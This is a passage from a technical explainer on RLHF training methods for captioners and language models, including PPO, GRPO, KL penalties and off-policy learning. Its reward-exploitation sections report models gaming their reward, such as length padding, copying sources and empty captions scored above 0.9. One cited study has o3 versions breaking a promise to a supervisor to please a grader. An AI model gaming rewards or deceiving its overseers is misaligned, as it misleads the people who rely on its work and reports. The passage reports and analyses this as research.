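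PPO also limits each update. Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several steps on each batch, and after the first step the batch no longer comes from the current policy. PPO corrects for this with an importance weight, the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one. Each word contributes the following to the objective, where A is its advantage:

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

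The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a typical value, raising the probability of "fruit on a market stall" from 0.2 increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.24. Lowering the probability of "the best fruit in the world" from 0.5 increases the objective only until it reaches 0.4. If a probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the full gradient in place, so the next step can correct it. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without a limit and 0.82 with clipping.

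Clipping limits the change in one round, but small changes add up over many rounds. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained without a reference model, drifted until its quality collapsed, even with clipping at ε = 0.0001. With a KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate ten times as high.

Self-critical training, which Rennie's team introduced, needs no value function. Its baseline is the reward of the greedy caption, which the model builds by choosing the most probable word at each step. This requires generating one extra caption per image. For the fruit stall, the greedy caption is "the best fruit in the world", with a reward of 0.1. Because that is well below the expected reward of 0.38, the variance of a single-draw gradient estimate falls only to about 0.13, compared with 0.04 when the expected reward is the baseline.

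Rennie and colleagues found that most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption early in training. With the greedy caption's score as the baseline, the gradient at first varied more than it did with a learned baseline, but later it varied less. Over four runs, the average CIDEr score was 110.4 for plain REINFORCE, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several outputs for the same input. It calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four captions of the fruit stall earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.283, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but has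 no value function.

| Method | Baseline for the fruit stall | "fruit on a market stall" | "types of fruit" | "the best fruit in the world" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a perfect value function | 0.38 | +0.52 | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Self-critical training | 0.1 | +0.80 | +0.40 | 0 |
| GRPO with the group above | 0.5 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give the same four advantages as rewards with proportionally larger gaps, although gaps this small may only be error in the reward model. If all four rewards are equal, the group provides no training signal.

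For short captions, the greedy caption's reward or a group's mean reward is usually a sensible baseline, since a value function requires another network just to assign credit among a dozen words. A value function is more useful for outputs of several hundred words.

### Where the KL penalty stops the model

With the penalty, training maximises

Σ p r − β Σ p log(p / p₀), summed over all captions

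The best policy has a simple form. Define a new distribution q by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

q = p₀ e^(r/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀ e^(r/β)

Rearranging this gives r = β log(qZ / p₀). Substituting that for r in the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

β log Z − β Σ p log(p / q)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The best policy is therefore q.

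For the fruit stall with β = 0.5, the result is:

| Caption | p₀ | r | p₀ × e^(r/β) | Best probability | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fruit on a market stall" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.46 | 0.485 |
| "types of fruit" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.485 |
| "the best fruit in the world" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.485 |

Training stops there because all three captions have the same value after the penalty (last column), so none is above the baseline and the expected update is zero. The expected reward has risen from 0.38 to 0.59, at a KL divergence of 0.21 nats. With a β of 0.1, the first caption's probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.97, while with a β of 5 it would rise only to 0.22.

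The arbitrary constant in rewards fitted to comparisons has no effect here because it multiplies every term and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

The penalty also keeps good captions rare if the reference model rarely produces them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, training can change the odds between two captions by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. A perfect caption that starts with a probability of 0.001 will stay below 0.01.

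In practice, training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a test in which a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and found that their model was still well short of it after two million samples. Longer training closed most of the gap.

### Summaries that copied the article

Ziegler's team at OpenAI worked with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Raters picked the best of four outputs for each input, and the team fitted the reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to four options. The team had earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as raters adjusted to the changing model.

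The easier tasks were to continue a passage of fiction cheerfully or with vivid description. Raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 judgements to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 judgements made no clear difference.

The summarisation experiments used 60,000 judgements for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles. Raters preferred summaries from the model trained with these judgements to those from a likelihood-trained model 97% of the time on Reddit and 80% on news. They also preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, which the researchers found worrying.

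The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, though it usually skipped greetings and other preamble. Copying kept the summaries truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the likelihood-trained model.

In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters liked the first three sentences of the source even more than the trained model's summaries, but the researchers thought that human summaries conveyed the overall message better. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. The paper suggests that raters worked fastest by choosing whichever summary copied from the source. A KL penalty offers little protection against this kind of failure, because the reward model was correctly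 reproducing the raters' choices.

The problem was harder to catch because raters judged the model's newest outputs during training, typically within about 30 minutes, which left the team little time to check the raters' work. Collecting judgements this way did seem to improve the summaries. Raters preferred them about 65% of the time to those from a model trained on 60,000 judgements of only the original GPT-2's outputs. However, single training runs varied a lot, so some of that gap may be due to chance.

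One run failed because a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that raters would like least. Raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers, who were asleep during the run, found the problem only after it had finished.

### Better raters, better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, changed how they collected judgements. Between rounds of training, they sent raters large batches of comparisons. They also gave raters detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

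The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The team trained its models with PPO and a KL penalty, starting from likelihood-trained models. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times as large. The larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still, and raters gave 45% of its summaries a perfect 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human ones. Without further training, it also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

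Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their preference rates by about five points, to around 65% for the larger model. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

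To settle the method's value, the researchers would have needed to spend the same money on new human-written summaries and train a model on those, which they could not afford. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. The experiment shows that the method can greatly improve a likelihood-trained summariser, but not whether comparing summaries was the best use of the raters' time.

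### Captions for sounds

The clearest test of the whole loop in captioning is *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025). Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues trained a small captioner at the chip company Qualcomm to describe recordings in a sentence. The captioner has about 15 million parameters and was first trained on 80,000 recordings with human captions. The second stage of training used no reference captions.

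The reward model builds on CLAP, a pair of networks trained to give a sound and its matching text similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent content). It joins CLAP's 512 numbers for the recording to the 512 for the caption, and a small network turns them into a score between 0 and 1. The team used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the model to comparisons.

The team had 1,473 comparisons on clips from the public AudioCaps dataset and 1,555 on clips from Clotho, also public, and used 80% of them for training. It kept only pairs on which all four annotators agreed, which removed noise but also meant that the reward model saw few pairs of captions close in quality. The team collected another 4,424 comparisons for Qualcomm's own recordings. It also made artificial pairs by matching a clip's caption with one from an unrelated clip.

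Training used a self-critical update. The captioner generated one sampled and one greedy caption for each clip, and the difference between their rewards weighted the update. People then compared the trained captioner's output with the original's. The "hard" clips from AudioCaps were the 250 with the lowest scores on an automatic metric. Those from the proprietary recordings were clips for which annotators had rejected both of the original model's captions.

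| Test clips | Trained captioner's win rate, judged by people | Its win rate by reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, ordinary | 47.97% | 51.80% |
| AudioCaps, hard | 53.93% | 59.14% |
| Proprietary, ordinary | 53.41% | 64.51% |
| Proprietary, hard | 59.11% | 69.88% |

A win rate below 50% means that people preferred the original captioner, as they did by a small margin on ordinary AudioCaps clips. The paper lists 707 ordinary and 250 hard AudioCaps clips, and seven raters judged 30 proprietary clips each. If each clip is counted once, only the 59.11% win rate is clearly higher than chance would produce between two equally good captioners.

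Still, the results follow a plausible pattern, with training helping most where the original captions were wrong. For one clip of men talking among bees, the caption described snoring before training and "a continuous buzzing of an insect" afterward. More comparisons also helped. Adding the Clotho pairs to the 1,178 AudioCaps training pairs raised the win rate on ordinary clips from 43.55% to 47.97%.

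In all four rows, the reward model's scores favour the trained captioner more than people do, by 4 to 5 points on AudioCaps and about 11 on the proprietary clips. A developer who looked only at the reward would have overestimated the improvement every time.

In early runs, the captioner had raised its reward by writing longer captions. Hegde and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward of any caption longer than 13 words:

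α × (1 − 13 / L) × (L − 13)

Here L is the caption's length and α is a weight, set to 0.4 for AudioCaps. The penalty for a 15-word caption is 0.4 × 0.133 × 2 = 0.11. For a 20-word caption it is 0.4 × 0.35 × 7 = 0.98, nearly all of a reward that cannot exceed 1. On the proprietary clips, where α was 1, the penalty for a 20-word caption is 2.45.

The formula therefore acts almost as a length limit. An accurate 20-word description of a complicated recording receives a lower reward than nearly any 13-word caption, even a wrong one. That may suit a device with a small screen, but the developers chose this limit, and no rater's judgement supports it.

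### Reward exploitation

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or over-optimisation, is a rise in the measured reward without a rise in the quality people care about. This can happen without the model intending it, because training makes any high-scoring output more likely, including outputs that score well by mistake.

The mistake can be in the reward model, as with the longer audio captions, or in the raters' judgements, as with the copied summaries. A KL penalty or new comparisons can help with a reward model's errors, but if raters take shortcuts, the developer has to change the instructions or the raters.

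A captioner can also exploit a score computed by a formula. Rennie and colleagues trained one captioner to raise METEOR, another score based on matching words with reference captions. METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3. When they trained on CIDEr instead, all the scores they reported improved, but they had to count the end-of-caption token as a word when computing CIDEr, because leaving it out led to fragments such as "with a".

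When a model exploits flaws in the reward model, its reward curve can look just like the curve from a successful run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the learned reward keeps climbing while people's true preference levels off and then falls. To see that change in preference, a developer has to ask people to judge outputs from several points in training.

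Warning signs that are easier to check include captions that grow steadily longer, phrases that recur across unrelated images, and a falling score on a metric that training doesn't use. Plotting the KL divergence also helps. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, it rose at first and then grew more slowly in well-tuned runs with a penalty, but kept growing in runs without a reference model. The level alone is a poor guide, because a divergence that ruined the 2.8-billion-parameter model did no immediate harm to a smaller model and a larger one.

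A model can also learn to please graders in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and taught copies of each version opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a version from late in the run broke a promise to a supervisor 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

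### How far a model can move before quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths for departing from the reference model, then had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Small departures improved the summaries, but larger ones made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences.

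Human judgements are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail, so in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. In this setup, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the large "gold" model judges outputs in place of a person, a smaller proxy model learns from those judgements, and the text-generating model is trained to raise the proxy's score. Researchers can measure the gold score throughout training at almost no cost. Gao's team found that the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then peaks and declines. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work found a similar decline in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

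Gao's team did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, output quality follows a bell curve, and the greatest possible gain, in standard deviations, is about

√(2 × min(K, log M))

where K is the KL divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons. (The full version also reduces M to allow for comparisons that are irrelevant to a given prompt.)

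Both limits follow from the fact that the best of N random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Always picking the best of N outputs produces a divergence of roughly log N nats, so a limit of K nats allows choosing among about e^K outputs. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so they can't identify the best of a much larger number. Once K exceeds log M, further divergence brings no more real improvement and increases the risk of exploitation.

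Under this rule, more data does little to solve the problem, because logarithms grow slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Stiennon and colleagues saw similarly slow returns, with each doubling of their data adding about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy. One of the summarisers in their over-optimisation test had reached a divergence of 250 nats, whereas log M for their entire dataset is about 11. The gap is very large, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a trained model also drifts in ways unrelated to the reward.

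To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 sampled responses and recorded the peak gold score as the number of samples grew. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The fit remained good when the team added enough noise to reverse a third of the judgements.

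The experiment involved no human judgements and did not update a policy, so log M is a rough guide to how much drift the data can support. A developer can use it to choose a range of β values to try, but still needs people to compare outputs from several of the resulting models to find the peak.

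## Training on outputs that have already been rated

A developer who already has rated captions can skip the reward model and train the captioner directly on the human scores. The captioner then can't exploit a reward model's mistakes. But other models wrote the rated captions, so almost nothing the current captioner would write has a score. Sharma and colleagues trained one captioner this way and, for comparison, another on-policy with a reward model.

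### Drawing captions from the rated set

The policy gradient is an average over captions sampled from the current captioner. Sharma and colleagues sampled from a different distribution, q, which nearly always produces a caption with a rating:

q(c | I) = (1 − ε) × D(c | I) + ε × U(c)

D is the distribution of rated captions for the image, U gives every possible caption the same probability, and ε is a small positive number. If an image has four rated captions, q gives each one a probability of about a quarter.

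An importance weight corrects for the change of distribution. It is the caption's probability under the current captioner, p, divided by its probability under q. Each sampled caption then contributes

(p / q) × (r − b) × ∇log p

to the update, where r is its rating and b is the baseline. Averaging over draws from q multiplies each term by q, which cancels the denominator and leaves p × (r − b) × ∇log p, as in on-policy training.

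The cancellation works only if q is above zero for every caption the captioner might generate, which is why the method includes U. A caption drawn from U will almost never have a rating, so the method sets its reward r to b, making r − b zero so that the caption contributes nothing.

The team set the baseline b to the average rating in the dataset, so training rewards captions rated above b and penalises those rated below it. In on-policy training, the baseline changes only the variance of the update, but here it also changes the expected update, because the method assumes a rating of b for every unrated caption.

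To prevent overfitting to the ratings, the team added ordinary likelihood training on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3.3 million web images whose captions come from the text descriptions in the pages' code. The full gradient is the likelihood gradient plus α times the policy gradient. Half of each batch came from the rated data and half from Conceptual Captions.

### Two rated captions out of three

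Suppose that people have rated only captions A and C for the fruit stall and that training draws each of them half the time. With a baseline of 0.5 and ε close to zero, the method gives:

| Caption | Logged rating | p | Importance weight | Estimated gradient on logit | Exact gradient if B deserves 0.5 | Exact gradient if B deserves 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "fruit on a market stall" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.104 | +0.104 | +0.080 |
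| B "types of fruit" | none | 0.3 | none | +0.036 | +0.036 | +0.120 |
| C "the best fruit in the world" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.140 | −0.140 | −0.200 |

For A's logit, drawing A contributes 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128, and drawing C contributes 1.0 × (−0.4) × (−0.2) = 0.08. The average is 0.104.

The method treats unrated captions as average, so its estimates are exactly right if B deserves a rating of 0.5, which equals the baseline. If B deserves 0.9, it should gain more than A does, but the estimate stays the same because the log contains no information about B. If B deserves 0, its exact gradient is −0.069, and training raises B when it should lower it.

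The importance weight also limits what the captioner can learn from good captions that it rarely writes. If the captioner gives each word of a twelve-word caption a probability of 0.6, the whole caption has a probability of about 0.002. With four rated captions for the image, its weight is about 0.009. Even a perfect caption has little effect on training at that weight, although the chance to learn from such captions is one reason to use off-policy data.

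### The results

The team tested the captioners on 1,000 images that were not in the ratings dataset, with different raters. Six people judged whether each caption was good, and three professional raters compared each caption with the one from the likelihood-trained baseline. "Much better" counted as 100, "slightly better" as 50 and "equal" as 0, with negative scores when the baseline's caption was better.

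| Captioner | Goodness | Informativeness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-trained baseline | 66.23% | – | – | – |
| The same, with added captions rated at least 0.5 | 66.68% | +1.78 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| The same, with added captions rated at least 0.7 | 65.83% | +0.70 | +0.68 | +0.23 |
| On-policy, with a reward model | 65.97% | −0.33 | −0.35 | +0.08 |
| Off-policy, with the human ratings | 68.42% | +7.45 | +5.90 | +1.69 |

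The paper prints the off-policy captioner's gain in goodness as 3.19%, but the two scores differ by 2.19 points.

Only off-policy training clearly improved the captions. Its score of +7.45 is a modest gain, equivalent to 15% of the captions being slightly better than the baseline's and the rest being equal. The original volunteers had only said whether a caption was good, yet the captions improved in informativeness, correctness and fluency. Training often removed details that the photograph didn't support, such as "half marathon" for a picture of runners.

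### Why adding the good captions did so little

A simpler way to use the ratings is to add the well-rated captions to the likelihood training data. A rating threshold of 0.5 supplied about 72,000 extra captions, and a threshold of 0.7 supplied about 51,000. Raters judged over 75% of the captions produced after this training to be as correct as the baseline's. More than half were identical to the baseline's, compared with fewer than 16% of the off-policy captioner's.

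Sharma and colleagues explain that the extra captions came from earlier models trained on the same data. The captioner already gave such captions a high probability, so training it to imitate them mostly reinforced what it already did. The poorly rated captions showed which of its tendencies were wrong, but likelihood training had to leave them out.

That explanation is plausible, but the captioners also trained on different amounts of rated data. The extra captions made up only about 2% of the merged dataset, while rated captions made up half of every batch in off-policy training. Without a run that gave the well-rated captions an equal share, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the negative examples.

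### An empty caption that scored above 0.9

For the on-policy captioner, the team fitted a reward model to the same ratings. The reward model predicted the human scores on test captions about as well as the model by Levinboim's team. But on-policy training needs scores for whatever the captioner writes, including badly formed text, and the rated captions all came from finished captioning models.

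When the team raised α, the weight of the policy gradient, to 100, the on-policy captioner began to produce the same output for every image, such as an empty string or a single full stop. The reward model scored these outputs above 0.9. The researchers added rules to catch some of the failures, but new ones kept appearing. Off-policy training, by contrast, improved as α increased in a test on 200 images.

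On-policy training also took over ten times as long to process the same number of examples, because the captioner had to generate each caption word by word. The reward model increased the number of parameters by 65%, and computing the gradients took more than twice the memory. Off-policy training needed about the same computing resources as likelihood training, because the captions already existed and the only change was to multiply each caption's gradient by a number.

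These results are weaker evidence against reward models in general. On-policy training used smaller batches because of memory limits, and it had no KL penalty. If the starting captioner gave an empty caption a probability of one in a million, a captioner that always wrote one would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the starting captioner. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be 1.38, more than the highest possible rating.

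The same α also usually has a weaker effect on the off-policy captioner. On-policy training counts every sampled caption in full, whereas off-policy training multiplies each caption by an importance weight that is usually small. This may partly explain why the off-policy captioner tolerated a high α.

### Weights that multiply

In the captioning experiment, no importance weight could be much larger than the number of rated captions for an image, because a probability can't exceed one. Most logs don't have this limit. If an older model sampled the outputs, q is the probability that model gave the output, and the weight is a product with one factor for each token. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *VESPO* that small differences at each token compound, so the variance of the weight grows exponentially with length.

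For example, if the current model gives every token 5% more probability than the old one did, the weight is 1.8 for a 12-token caption and about 280,000 for a 257-token one. If it gives every token 5% less, the weights are 0.54 and about 0.000002.

A few huge weights can then outweigh the rest of the data. Suppose each token's ratio is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The usual formula gives 130,000 logged captions an effective sample size of about 81,000 if each caption has 12 tokens, but only about five if each has 257.

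The simplest remedy is to clip the weights at a maximum. This reduces the variance but introduces bias, because the outputs with the largest weights no longer count in full. Another option is to take the nth root of the weight of an n-token output. Shen and colleagues point out that this gives a short text and a long one the same weight if their average token ratios match, even though their true weights are very different.

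A third remedy is to weight each token only by its own ratio. This corrects for the model's choice of the next token but ignores how likely the model was to write the preceding tokens. Pang and He (2020) switched to this approximation in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* after finding that the full product made training slow and sensitive to its settings.

Their log consisted of texts written by people, for which no logging probabilities exist. They assumed that every text was equally likely, so each token's weight was its probability under the current model. They also set a minimum weight, as high as 0.2 in some runs, so that unlikely tokens still had some influence. The reward for a token was the sum of its probability and those of the next few tokens under a likelihood-trained model.

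Raters compared the new models' outputs with those of likelihood-trained models on 200 examples per task. They preferred the new model's questions about a passage 38% of the time and the likelihood-trained model's 28.5%, with ties making up the rest. For news summaries, the figures were 37.5% and 24.5%. But the new models gave many human-written texts a much lower probability than the likelihood-trained models did. The weights favour words to which the model already assigns a high probability, which improves the typical output but reduces variety.

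### Logs with one output per input

Commercial translation systems usually show only their most probable translation, to avoid giving users a worse one. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, add that companies are reluctant to update a live system directly from feedback, which may be hostile or unrepresentative. Companies therefore have large logs with a single output per input, chosen with a probability of 1. Standard theory requires the logging system to try alternatives, so it doesn't guarantee that learning from such logs will work.

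When the logging probability is 1, the importance weight is the output's probability under the current model, and training maximises the average of rating times probability. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that this objective has a useless maximum. If all ratings are positive, the objective is highest when the model gives every logged output, including the worst, a probability of 1.

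The remedy they analyse, reweighting, divides the sum of rating × probability by the sum of the probabilities. Suppose that a log contains one caption for each of three photographs, with ratings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

| Probabilities of the three logged captions | Plain objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

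With reweighting, raising the probability of a bad caption lowers the objective, so training no longer favours every caption in the log. But the new maximum is also unsatisfactory, because it keeps only the top-rated caption and removes the one rated 0.5. The freed probability may go to a worse caption that nobody has rated.

The "doubly robust" method fills that gap with a reward model. It starts from the reward model's score for every possible output, then uses the human ratings to correct the errors on the logged ones. In the fruit-stall example, the ratings for A and C cancel any errors in the reward model's predictions for those two. Suppose B deserves 0.9 and the reward model predicts 0.8. The gradients for A, B and C become +0.086, +0.099 and −0.185, much closer to the exact +0.08, +0.12 and −0.20 than the estimates that treat B as average.

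Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested both remedies with simulated ratings computed from BLEU. They adapted a German–English system to TED talks, starting from a BLEU of 22.76. Reweighting alone added 0.67 points, reweighting with a reward model added 2.02, and tuning on reference translations added 2.82. For French news, the same three methods added 0.94, 1.13 and 2.81 points.

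Training on logs of randomly sampled translations gave almost the same results as training on logs of only the most likely ones. The researchers suggest that varied inputs provide the exploration that would otherwise come from random sampling, since the same word appears in many sentences and the system translates it differently depending on the context. The same could happen with captions, where "fruit" might earn a good rating for one photograph and a bad one for another.

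However, the translation system in this test was not a neural network, and training adjusted only 12 to 14 numbers that set the importance of its components. A neural captioner has millions of parameters and can change the probability it assigns to one caption without learning anything general.

Reweighting is also harder with neural networks because the sum of probabilities covers the whole log and changes after every update. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a workaround that computes the sum with the model's parameters from an earlier step. These remedies can't make up for bad ratings, though. Similar methods worked for neural translation with simulated ratings on eBay's product titles, so Kreutzer and colleagues blame the failure with real customers on unreliable star ratings.

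### Old outputs in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same problem because they often generate outputs in large batches or on separate machines, so the model has changed by the time it trains on them. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many ways to train on these outputs without full importance weights.

Dropping the weights altogether is risky because of the bad outputs. Each time training draws caption C, it changes C's logit by −0.4 × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability of writing C. As p approaches zero, the change approaches −0.4, so training keeps pushing down a caption that the model already almost never writes. On-policy training avoids this problem because it rarely samples such a caption.

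*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that the objective has no upper limit in this case. Its method, TOPR, gives good outputs a fixed weight of 1, as in likelihood training. It weights bad outputs by their importance weight, capped at 1, so they lose influence as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

The table compares the weights that several methods give an output whose probability is now a hundredth of its logged value, or a hundred times that value:

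| Method | Good output, now 1/100 as likely | Bad output, now 1/100 as likely | Good output, now 100 times as likely | Bad output, now 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training on good outputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No importance weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
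| VESPO | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |

TOPR gives good outputs a weight of 1, so a model can learn from a good text that it would almost never write. The method used by Sharma's team cannot do this well.

Le Roux and colleagues tested these ideas on school mathematics problems with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model. A program marked each logged solution as right or wrong. Training without weights helped at first, but the model eventually produced mostly invalid answers. PPO stopped improving early, while TOPR kept improving. Training only on correct solutions was stable but produced a less accurate model than training on both correct and incorrect ones.

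Full importance weights did as well as TOPR under the default settings, which limited the size of each update. With a looser limit and wrong solutions making up 60% of the examples, training with full weights made the model worse, while TOPR still improved it.

Shen and colleagues replace the cutoff with a smooth function of the whole-output weight. The function is largest when the weight is near 1, meaning that the current model and the logging model give the output similar probabilities, and falls towards zero as the weight moves away from 1 in either direction. With eight updates per batch of generated outputs, their method averaged 70.0% on four mathematics tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it tied with the best alternative at 60.9%. The method is best suited to data that is only slightly out of date,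 since outputs whose probability has changed a lot have almost no effect on training.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) uses a random test to choose which tokens to treat as if the current model had written them, and keeps the importance weight for the rest. *ASymPO* (2026) balances the total influence of good and bad outputs instead of using the logging model's probabilities, which makes it useful when a log contains only texts and scores.

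### A KL penalty in place of weights

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that GRPO-style training needs importance weights less than people assume. They derive its basic update, (reward − group average) × ∇log p, without assuming that the current model wrote the outputs. In their analysis, GRPO's clipping matters much more than its importance weights because clipping keeps each update small.

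The derivation doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy, as they show with an example of three possible outputs. In the fruit stall example, suppose people have rated all three captions and the log is 1% A, 49% B and 50% C. The average rating is 0.304. Without importance weights, each caption's logit changes by its share of the log times the difference between its rating and the average, which is +0.006 for A, +0.096 for B and −0.102 for C. These numbers don't depend on the current probabilities, so B's logit keeps rising sixteen times as fast as A's. The captioner ends up always writing "types of fruit", even though A has the higher rating.

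In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that, within a broad class of off-policy methods, only two approaches can leave the best policy unchanged once training has reached it. One uses importance weights for whole outputs, which increases variance. The other uses a KL penalty with the right baseline.

The KL approach works because, at the best policy, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every caption (0.485 in the earlier fruit-stall example). The average of this value over an image's logged captions is then also 0.485, so using that average as the baseline makes every advantage zero. This is true for any mixture of captions in the log, so training stops at the best policy without importance weights.

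If only A and C are rated, this update makes A about twice as likely as C but does not determine how much probability B should have. Cao and colleagues can therefore guarantee a good result only when the log covers everything any candidate policy might generate.

Lowering the baseline by a small amount δ reduces that requirement. It adds δ × ∇log p to the update for every logged output, which is equivalent to adding a little likelihood training on the log. This lowers B's probability because B isn't in the log. Training thus treats unrated outputs as slightly worse than average, whereas the method used by Sharma's team treats them as average. In return, the trained model should do nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the log covers well. This result is theoretical, and a real captioner may not meet its assumptions about the set of possible policies.

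Experiments only partly support the lower baseline. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares training with a lower baseline to GRPO on seven mathematics tests. The lower baseline averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%, but the lower baseline did better on four tests and worse on three.

Le Roux and colleagues found that a baseline above the average reward worked best. In their method, TOPR, raising the baseline gives wrong solutions more influence, and accuracy peaked when correct solutions had only 10–20% of the total influence. The two findings are compatible because TOPR reduces the weight of a bad output as it becomes rare. Without that safeguard, a lower baseline is safer because it puts less emphasis on bad outputs.

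Most of these tests used automatically marked mathematics problems, and the outputs came from recent versions of the same model. A set of human-rated captions from several older captioners is noisier and further from what the current model would write. The KL approach would still be easy to try on such a set, because it needs only a frozen copy of the starting captioner and several rated captions per image. The dataset used by Sharma's team averages 4.5 per image.

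The approach doesn't work in this form when each input has only one rated output, because the group average then equals that output's score and the advantage is always zero. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this kind of data, in which each prompt has one response and a judgement such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

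## Training directly on preferred and rejected outputs

Developers can use comparisons in two stages, first fitting a reward model and then training a captioner to write captions that score higher under that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged the two stages. Its method, DPO, trains the captioner on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs and doesn't need a separate reward model or captions generated during training.

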